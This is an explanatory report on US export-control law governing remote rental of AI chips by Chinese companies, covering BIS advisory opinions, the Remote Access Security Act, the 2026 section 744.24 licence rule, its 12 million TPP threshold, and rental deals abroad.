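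The same hardware could let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator and the customer agree on a program that counts the operations and reports only the total. The customer runs this program alongside its training inside the protected area. The processor produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains a digital fingerprint of the software it loaded. The regulator checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. If both checks pass, the regulator can trust the total without seeing the model or the data.

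Heim and colleagues suggested that customers could also use this method to prove that they had got a particular result on a particular safety test, or that they had or had not trained on a particular dataset. Providers can't check any of this from power or network readings. But in 2024 nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and one proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive information to the verifier.

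An attestation describes only the chips that produced it. The customer in the example could prove that one cluster performed less than 10²⁵ FLOP and continue the training on another. To rule that out, the regulator would need every provider to contribute to a list of all the customer's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, which would add hardware that can prove certain operations did not take place. Work on FlexHEG is still at an early stage.

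Customers would also need a reason to take part. An honest developer might welcome a way to answer a regulator's questions without handing over its code, but a developer with something to hide would decline. A provider could require attestation from anyone renting more than, say, 10,000 chips, so that refusing would be a reason to investigate.

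## Why renting a chip was not an export

A cloud provider has little reason to turn away a paying customer unless the law requires it to. For many years US export law seldom did, because it restricts sending goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip over the internet normally receives none of these.

### Items and services

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use the term "items" for goods, software and technology. Technology here means information for making or using something, such as designs and manuals. A company may need a licence to send an item out of the United States (an export), to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to hand it to someone else within a foreign country (an in-country transfer).

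Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 1,000 H200s from the United States and rents them to an AI developer in Shanghai. Shipping the chips to Malaysia is an export, and BIS can require a licence for it. The chips then stay in Malaysia while the developer sends its code and data there and receives the trained model's weights back. The code and data were Chinese to begin with, and US rules have not controlled model weights, apart from a short-lived attempt in 2025.

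A developer that rents chips remotely gets much of the benefit of owning them, but nobody has sent it a controlled item, so the rental does not need the licence that a sale would have required.

### The advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014

In October 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

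The letter also addressed whether a provider becomes an exporter when a foreign customer downloads its results. BIS thought it does not, because the customer gets the main benefit of the download. But the customer can't be the exporter either, since the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. Unless the provider is acting as the customer's agent, the download therefore has no exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this logic somewhat at odds with normal export law.

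The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that runs on a provider's server. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no one exports the software, even if the user is a foreign government and the software includes strong encryption. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the user works with the software exactly as if it were installed on a local hard drive.

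The same objection applies to chips, since a model trained on rented H200s is as good as one trained on H200s the developer owns. A provider can still cut off a tenant at any moment, as Egan and Heim pointed out, which is a good reason to treat rental more leniently. BIS relied instead on the definition of an export, which applies in the same way to one chip as to 100,000.

### What the law already restricted

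The 2009 opinion left several restrictions in place. Any software or technical instructions the provider sends the customer are items subject to the EAR, unless they are publicly available. Whether the provider needs a licence depends on what it is sending, where and to whom. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, known as a "deemed export", can also require a licence. BIS addressed deemed exports in another cloud opinion in January 2011, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. An American engineer who only keeps the rented servers running is unlikely to need a licence, but one who explains controlled chip designs to the customer might.

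Some restrictions apply to people rather than items. US persons need a licence to provide any service they know will directly assist missile programmes in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS confirmed that this includes cloud computing. But a provider that can't see what its customers run will seldom have that knowledge. The Treasury's sanctions also cover services, so an American provider may need a separate licence to serve sanctioned people or countries.

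The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also restrict remote use by placing conditions on hardware exports. In 2009, a company could export certain computers without an individual licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS said that this condition still applied to computers in a cloud, unless the cloud spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. That exemption would be hard to justify for AI chips today, because a provider that rents out whole servers by the hour knows which customer is using each one.

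None of this covered an ordinary Chinese company training a commercial chatbot. Even a company on the Entity List could generally rent chips, because the list restricts the supply of items rather than services. To close the gap, regulators would have to tie a rule to an item, the conduct of a US person or a condition on a licence, or Congress would have to give BIS power over the service itself.

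### The AI Diffusion Rule

In July 2023, members of the House introduced a bill to stop US persons from supporting the remote use of restricted chips by companies in China. It would have expanded an existing restriction on US persons' support for weapons, but a foreign cloud company with no American staff could still have given Chinese companies remote access to the chips. The bill did not become law.

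The Biden administration tried regulation instead. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited exports of AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The initial threshold for controlling weights was 10²⁶ training operations.

A model trained in Malaysia would normally be a Malaysian product, outside US jurisdiction. The rule adapted an older principle, under which the EAR cover some foreign goods if the factory that made them depends on American technology. It in effect treated the data centre as a factory and the model as its product. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), model weights would be subject to the EAR if they came from a foreign plant whose major components included controlled chips.

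BIS then added a warning for cloud providers to its list of "red flags", circumstances a company should look into before going ahead with a deal. The warning applied when a provider helped train one of these models for a company that was headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, outside a short list of trusted countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would later export the weights without a licence and that the provider would have aided the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to get one.

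The warning applied only if the weights moved. If the Shanghai developer kept its model in Malaysia and served its users from there, it might never export the weights, and under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion its users would not receive them either. The warning also did not cover smaller models or running a model that had already been trained.

Another part of the rule restricted rentals through a licence condition. Buyers in the trusted countries could receive chips without an individual licence if they signed a certification. They promised, among other things, not to rent the chips to companies from outside those countries for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. The exporter had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H200s. The rental restriction applied even if the weights never moved,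 but it too covered only training, and it bound only buyers who had signed the certification.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The May 2025 guidance

Also in 2025, BIS warned companies that existing rules could apply to some rentals. Access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence or weapons programmes in China and other D:5 countries. Providing that access could therefore require a licence under the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. These controls can apply to goods and activities that would otherwise need no licence, if the company knows of a dangerous use.

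The guidance created no general duty to check customers. Whether it applied depended on the purpose of the work and, for services, on the conduct of US persons, much as in the 2009 opinion on missiles. Its main weakness is that a model could be used in ways the provider doesn't know about. Almost any capable language model could help an intelligence agency translate intercepted messages, but a provider that rents chips to a shopping company has no particular reason to expect that use. If the customer is a military research institute, the provider may well know enough to need a licence. Most large Chinese AI developers fall between these cases, and a cautious provider might refuse them while a competitor accepts them.

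### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler introduced the current version of the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, after an earlier version passed the House without becoming law. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of BIS's powers, to let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the case for it in the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

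The text that the House passed, published as U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access by several conditions:

- A foreign person gains access to an item under US jurisdiction.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
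- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

This definition covers the Shanghai developer whether the chips are in Malaysia or Virginia. It would also cover a Chinese student in Boston who logs into a server in Virginia. It isn't limited to chips, so BIS could use it to restrict online software too. The law firm Baker McKenzie mentions both kinds of service and infers from the last condition that BIS might not restrict some services.

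The bill's wording has problems. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered people from countries of concern such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the version that passed covers any "foreign person", including a British start-up, so he may have been thinking of a different draft. A Delaware subsidiary of the Shanghai developer would probably not count as a foreign person, because it is an American company. To cover it, BIS would need the kind of ownership test it already uses for chip shipments, and it is unclear whether the definition allows one.

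The reference to negligence is also awkward because it describes the foreign person's access, but the party most likely to be negligent is the provider that failed to check who the customer was. Other parts of the bill do prohibit providing remote access without authorisation, so BIS could presumably write rules for careless providers. The bill does not lower the standard of proof for criminal liability.

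Even if the bill becomes law, nothing will change for cloud providers until the Secretary makes the necessary determination and BIS writes regulations. The Commerce Department would have to tell two congressional committees what risk it was addressing and how the regulations might affect the economy, but it would not need their approval. The bill contains no customer identification procedure, so BIS would have to design one or leave providers to work out how to avoid serving prohibited customers.

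The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, after a unanimous vote in committee, according to Congressman Lawler's office. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a companion bill from Senator David McCormick had been pending since December 2025. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows no Senate vote.

In early December 2026 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists three bills now in the House version, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. Unless it passes in some form before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have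 to reintroduce it.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

Three days after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that made it easier to sell H200s and similar chips to China but set conditions on who could use them remotely. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports. Under the new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application individually if the exporter meets the conditions.

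The exporter must describe to BIS the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, including military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. The exporter must also list the customers to whom the buyer intends to rent the chips, if they or their ultimate parents are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips must not give prohibited users remote access to models trained on them, and it needs BIS's agreement to transfer those models to anyone it has not disclosed.

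These are the first US export rules described here that make a foreign buyer's KYC procedures a condition of getting the chips. They are much less detailed than the 2024 identification proposal. The preamble calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the rule doesn't specify which documents the buyer should collect, how it should trace owners or how often it should repeat the checks. BIS can reject an application if the procedures look weak. Only about 100 extra applications are expected each year, so BIS staff could plausibly read them all.

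The list of users is harder to keep accurate. Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 8,000 H200s and plans to rent them to 300 Chinese businesses. The exporter sends BIS their names. A month after the chips arrive, another 50 customers sign up. The rule does not specify how to add them or whether the buyer must wait for approval before serving them. BIS plans to "routinely confirm" the accuracy of what exporters certify, but checking who is logged into a data centre in China would be difficult without the Chinese government's cooperation. If the buyer breaks its promises, the most practical penalty is probably to refuse it more chips.

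These conditions are part of a licence, so they do not apply to chips that reached China by other routes or that companies rent in other countries. BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for sales to Chinese companies outside China. The Shanghai developer could therefore hope for a licence to put H200s in a data centre in China, but would probably be refused one for its own data centre in Malaysia. At the time, it could still rent the same chips from the Malaysian company next door without a licence.

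### Whether BIS needs new powers

Lawler and his supporters argue that BIS needs the Remote Access Security Act because existing law does not cover remote access. Representative Gabe Amo said more cautiously that the law does not "explicitly" cover it. If they are right, a BIS rule requiring a licence for the rental itself could fail in court.

The 2018 Act supports their view. It defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. It gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and over the activities of US persons in a few listed fields such as weapons and foreign military intelligence. Renting a chip to a company that wants to train a chatbot doesn't meet that definition, and it falls outside both kinds of authority.

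The government could still argue that BIS has the power to regulate rentals. The advisory opinions interpreted BIS's own regulations, which it can change. Each opinion also addressed only the facts in one enquirer's letter, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The Act also allows BIS to take any other action that is necessary to carry it out and not prohibited by law. BIS cited this power, among others, when it imposed the conditions on H200s. A government lawyer could argue that a rule on rentals is necessary to carry out the Act because controls on shipments are pointless if the same companies can rent the chips.

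That argument seems weak for a rule covering all rentals. A power to carry out a law about items probably doesn't extend to services that involve no export of an item, especially when Congress listed the services it wanted to control. The argument is much stronger for conditions on chips that are about to leave the country, since BIS can refuse those exports altogether. So the answer depends largely on where the chips are. The table assumes that the Shanghai developer is training a commercial chatbot and has no known links to weapons or military intelligence.

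| What the developer rents | What BIS can do under the 2018 Act | What the Remote Access Security Act would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips about to leave the United States for Malaysia | Refuse the export or set conditions on who may use the chips | Power over the rental as well |
| Chips already in Malaysia, shipped without conditions | Little, until someone moves or resells them | Power to require a licence for the rental |
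| Chips in Virginia | Probably nothing, since no item leaves the country | Power to require a licence for the rental |
| Chips in Virginia, through a Delaware subsidiary | Probably nothing | Unclear, since the subsidiary is probably not a "foreign person" |

The president can also regulate American clouds through emergency powers, because those powers do not require an export. The 2024 identification proposal relied on them.

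BIS issued its November 2026 licence rule without waiting for Congress. The rule still depends on an item moving, and Wiley thinks it narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

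## The 2026 US licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to supply AI chips to any foreign data centre that will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement is in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 15 CFR 744.24, and it applies to both chip exporters and the companies that run the data centres.

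The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the requirement as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it had not written the rule and attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual drafting may explain some of the rule's loose wording, which BIS staff will now have to interpret.

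### How a rule about chips reaches rental

BIS has power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and renting out a chip is normally none of these. The new section therefore uses an end-use control, which requires a licence depending on what the buyer will do with an item. For example, a company may need a licence to sell an ordinary pump if it knows the pump will go into a chemical weapons plant. In section 744.24, the restricted use is supplying computing power to certain companies.

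The rule is easy to apply to new shipments, because someone has to export the chips and BIS can ask what they are for, but harder to apply to chips already abroad. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item does not move. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control therefore applies when a data centre that had no significant business with Chinese companies begins to do such business, whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original sale.

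This is probably the part of the rule most open to a legal challenge. A data centre operator that rents chips first to a Korean company and then to a Chinese one could argue that the end use, renting out computing power, has not changed. BIS would answer that it has defined service to Chinese companies above a certain volume as a separate use.

The duty is tied to the chips, so it also applies to a Japanese operator with no American staff. Buying servers assembled elsewhere does not remove the duty. The EAR normally ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that this "de minimis" allowance does not apply here when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

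### Which chips the rule covers

The control covers most items in two export categories, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, along with related software and technology. It also covers some products that contain such chips but fall into other categories because they use encryption. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The main threshold for a chip is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating, so the control covers every recent Nvidia chip designed for large-scale training.

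Suppose a company in Osaka plans a data centre with 3,000 H100s. US law requires a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to some countries, but Japan is not one of them, so whether these chips need a licence depends on who will use them.

### What the exporter and the operator have to know

An exporter needs a licence under section 744.24 if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the data centre will provide the restricted service. As in the 2024 proposal, a company can have knowledge without being certain, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. If the Osaka company's business plan names a Shanghai developer as its main tenant, the exporter clearly knows. If the Osaka company has no customers yet, the exporter probably does not know. The Osaka company itself would then need a licence before its Chinese business passed the threshold.

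The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. In practice this is a KYC duty for foreign data centres. The 2024 proposal would have told American providers which names, addresses and payment details to collect. Foreign operators have a different incentive, because they risk breaking US export law and losing access to chips if they overlook something they should have noticed.

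The restriction covers "direct or indirect" access. If the Osaka company leases 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents them to customers in Shanghai, the restriction applies to those customers' access too. But the operator may see only the reseller's name. The operator could require the reseller to disclose every customer above a certain size, or it could accept a signed promise that the reseller has no Chinese customers. Accepting the promise would be risky if the reseller's website were in Chinese and quoted prices in yuan.

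### Whose headquarters count

A customer counts if it has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or if its ultimate parent does. China, which here includes Hong Kong, is by far the most important of these countries. In January 2025 the D:5 group had 22 members, including Russia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

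The data centre can be in any foreign country. Some early coverage confused its location with the nationality of the companies it serves. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described limits on sales to data centres in embargoed nations, but those sales needed licences long before this rule.

BIS already applied the headquarters test to purchases, as its May 2026 guidance confirmed. Officials had feared that Chinese firms were using overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwells, Nvidia's successors to the H100 and H200 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Section 744.24 applies the same test to rentals, but only above the threshold.

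The table shows how the test might work for five customers of the Osaka data centre.

| Customer | H100s | TPP (millions) | Does it count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game studio in Shanghai | 300 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Tokyo subsidiary of a Shenzhen carmaker | 300 | 4.75 | Yes, because of its parent |
| Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker | 200 | 3.16 | Probably, because its own head office is in Shanghai |
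| Singapore AI company with a Chinese founder and a Cayman parent | 2,000 | 31.65 | Probably not |
| Japanese university | 200 | 3.16 | No |

The Singapore company described earlier, in which Chinese citizens own 71% of the shares, rents more than twice as many chips as the first three customers together. It probably still falls outside the rule as long as its managers really work in Singapore. Due diligence would turn up the Beijing investor's 26% stake. That stake would not show that the company is headquartered in China, but the operator would have to treat it as a reason to check where the company is really run.

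### Counting to 12 million TPP

The licence requirement applies when the computing power supplied to these companies exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12 million. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, an H100 rates:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips

An operator can therefore supply 758 H100s without a licence, and the 759th takes it over the limit. The rating agrees with the AI Diffusion Rule's arithmetic, in which 790 million TPP was equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each. Running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform:

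758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72. Nvidia advertises about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip in its GB200 rack, not counting the faster mode that skips zeros. That gives a TPP of 40,000 per chip and 2.88 million per rack, so the fifth rack crosses the threshold.

The newer GB300 rack is faster with 4-bit numbers, though not with 16-bit ones. Each of its chips performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The EAR use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so each chip rates about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

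| Hardware | TPP per chip | Most chips below the threshold | Whole servers or racks | 16-bit FLOP in 90 days at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 servers of 8 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

(The FLOP figures are for the number of chips in the third column.)

Under the limit, a Chinese company that trains with 16-bit numbers gets about a third less computation from GB300s than from H100s. The difference matters less for running finished models, which can often use 4-bit numbers.

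### Is the threshold too low or too high?

BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, a level of computing power that it says "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". That is small for training the most capable models. A cluster of that size would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU AI Act, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $13 million a year, which a Chinese bank or carmaker with no plans to compete with OpenAI could afford. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold among the main issues that industry should consider commenting on.

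The best argument for a low threshold is that customers can split their work. A Chinese developer that wanted 32,500 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, would need about 43 unconnected data centres to stay below the threshold at each. If BIS had set the threshold at 120 million TPP, five would be enough. A low threshold also helps cover inference, since a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many users. BIS says it is concerned about both training and running models for military and intelligence uses.

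The threshold could even be too high for those uses. An intelligence agency could use 300 Blackwell chips to adapt an openly available model or search for software vulnerabilities without anyone needing a licence under this section. The older controls on military and intelligence users would still apply, but only if the supplier knew it was serving such a user.

The limit is on processing speed, so the operator only has to count chips. It doesn't have to estimate utilisation or tell training from inference, which makes the rule much easier to follow than the 2024 proposal to report large training runs. Like any TPP limit, however, the rule doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the chips.

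### Adding up customers and linked sites

None of the three customers that count in Osaka exceeds 12 million TPP alone, but together they use 800 chips with a combined TPP of 12.66 million. The operator therefore needs a licence only if the limit applies to all of them together. The preamble refers in one place to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country and elsewhere to "companies". Law firms' summaries differ too. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural. The word "aggregate" suggests a combined total, and a careful operator would assume that meaning until BIS clarifies the point.

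A combined total makes it much harder to evade the rule through several accounts at one data centre, since it doesn't matter how the customers divide the chips among themselves. But it has the odd effect that the number of chips a small customer can rent without a licence depends on how many the others already use. If the Shanghai studio and the Shenzhen carmaker's subsidiary already use 600 chips, the German carmaker's subsidiary can rent 158 without anyone needing a licence, whereas it could rent 758 if it arrived first.

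The operator must also add up computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Osaka company has a second site in Tokyo and each site supplies 500 H100s to Chinese companies, their combined total is 15.8 million TPP, although each site alone is below 8 million.

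This provision prevents an operator from dividing a large cluster between two buildings on the same street to stay under the limit. It may also require a large cloud company to treat most of its network as one data centre, because such companies sell services that copy data and shift work between sites. The company's routine business with Chinese retailers and manufacturers in a dozen countries could then exceed the limit in total, even if no single customer came close.

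Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest. That might reduce the total an operator has to count, but it could also undermine the rule. If ten unconnected sites each get their own allowance of 12 million TPP, one company could supply 7,580 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. Those customers would find it harder to train one large model across the sites, but they could still use the chips for smaller models and inference.

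The provision also seems to assume that the operator creates the links. Suppose a Shanghai developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and connects them with its own software. The sites now share one workload, but no operator can see the other three sites, and it would be hard to show that any of them knew about the links. To enforce the limit, somebody would have to combine the companies' customer records, which is difficult with American clouds and would be harder across several countries.

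### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

Chinese internet companies use large numbers of AI chips for recommendations, so the exemption spares much ordinary commerce. But the same chips can train a language model. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and says it uses 700 to recommend videos and 300 to run a chatbot. If the 700 don't count, the company is far below the threshold. It could then use them to train a language model at night, when fewer people watch videos, and its bill would stay the same.

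The operator could look at power use and network traffic for signs of a change. But recommender systems need training too, and some recent ones are built much like language models. None of the classifiers described earlier was designed to distinguish between kinds of training. A promise from the customer in the contract, with a right for the operator to inspect the work, might be more useful. The operator would also have a defence if the customer lied convincingly, because the rule depends on what the operator knew.

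BIS could have avoided the problem by requiring a licence for all large customers and routinely approving applications for recommender systems. It would then have had a record of which customers claimed to run these systems, but it would also have received many more applications for work it considers harmless.

### How BIS will judge licence applications

BIS will review applications case by case, presuming neither approval nor refusal. The rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies headquartered in D:5 countries to train advanced models with American chips. A licence for a Shanghai AI developer that wants 20,000 chips therefore seems unlikely, while a carmaker that wants 1,000 to simulate crashes has a better chance.

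The January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China suggests what BIS might ask for. It required the buyer's KYC procedures and a list of remote users. It also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An Osaka operator could offer similar information about its tenants and give BIS the right to inspect its usage records.

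The two policies are somewhat inconsistent. In January BIS kept its presumption of refusing sales to Chinese companies outside China. If that still holds, a Shanghai developer that wants to own 1,000 chips in Japan should expect a refusal, but a Japanese company that wants to rent it the same chips would have its application considered on its merits. The difference makes some sense if, as Egan and Heim thought, renting is safer than selling because the provider can cut off the customer, but that depends on the provider being willing to do so.

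### The deadline for existing services

A data centre that already provided this volume of service before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. An operator that applies in late January takes a considerable risk of not having the licence in time. It could instead reduce its service to Chinese customers to 12 million TPP or less, or stop serving them.

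An operator that does none of these will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd, because BIS can impose its ordinary fines if continuing the service is a violation, and has no obvious basis for demanding a licence if it isn't. The wording may reflect doubt about whether a data centre transfers anything when it continues an existing service. The threat is still real for a company that needs new chips every few years. Morrison Foerster also asks how the deadline interacts with the recommender exemption, which matters to operators whose existing Chinese customers do both exempt and non-exempt work.

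Qualifying chip shipments that were already in transit when the rule took effect have a shorter grace period and can be completed within 30 days. The period runs to Monday 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### The dispute about past deployments

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If BIS believes some of those arrangements already needed a licence, the companies that supplied the chips could face penalties for deals they thought were lawful.

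The preamble contains one possible basis for such a claim. It describes the older headquarters rule as requiring a licence to export chips "for" entities with a Chinese parent. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips in 2025 to fill a building that a Shanghai developer had leased in full before construction. A prosecutor could argue that the chips were for the developer and that the Malaysian company was only holding them.

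The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the suppliers a good answer, and Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar foreign data centres from offering such access before this rule. The 90-day period also supports their case, since there would be little reason to give operators three months to get a licence for a service that was already illegal. The argument is weaker for a supplier that helped to disguise the real customer or knew of a military user.

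### Licences for shipments to five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

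Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the transactions are reported to BIS. Stan describes the reports as monthly. The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud provider's data centre in Malaysia can be exempt from the location-based requirement but still need a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP.

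| Data centre | Licence because of location? | Licence for serving Chinese companies above 12 million TPP? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese company in Osaka | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | No, if the transactions are reported | Yes |
| Any company in Virginia | No | No |

Malaysian and Singaporean companies could fairly complain that the exemption favours their American competitors regardless of how carefully either checks its customers. BIS could reply that it can examine an American parent's records and prosecute its managers, which is hard to do with a foreign firm. That is a reasonable ground for the distinction, but the exemption also makes an American headquarters valuable to smugglers. The monthly reports help only if somebody compares them with the chips actually in the data centre.

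The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department will consider import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. It may also put individual companies on the Entity List. These threats could persuade a government to inspect data centres that American officials can't easily visit.

### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

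A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by designing its own AI chip and having a factory in another country make it. An earlier rule requires manufacturers and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country subject to a licence requirement for AI chips. This closes off one alternative for companies that can no longer rent, though it does not directly affect rental.

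BIS also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not been enforced but was still in the regulations. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned that this or a later administration could still decide to enforce it. The removal ended the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the export category for model weights. If a Chinese company lawfully trains a model abroad, US rules therefore no longer classify its weights as a controlled item.

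### Data centres inside the United States

The preamble describes the new control as covering data centres "wherever located", but chips that stay in Virginia undergo no export, reexport or in-country transfer. A Shanghai developer may not rent 759 H100s in Osaka without a licence, but it can apparently rent 20,000 in Virginia without one, unless sanctions or the controls on military uses apply. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

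American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer, which is one possible defence of this gap. But they would first have to know who the customer was, and American providers still have no general duty to find out.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, praised the rule as an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Closing the remaining rental loophole would probably take an act of Congress. The Remote Access Security Act, still waiting in the Senate, would let BIS control the rental itself wherever the chips are. BIS can fix the rule's unclear wording without Congress, and it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, a month before existing services need their licences.

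## How Chinese companies have used chips abroad and how rules are enforced

Chinese companies were renting AI chips abroad well before BIS introduced section 744.24 in November 2026. This was usually legal under the rules of the time, although smuggling the same chips into China was illegal. The best-known case, that of the Singapore company Megaspeed, involves both ordinary rental and alleged smuggling.

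### ByteDance in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the Southeast Asian provider Aolani Cloud would install them in about 500 Blackwell systems, probably at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted the chips to do AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

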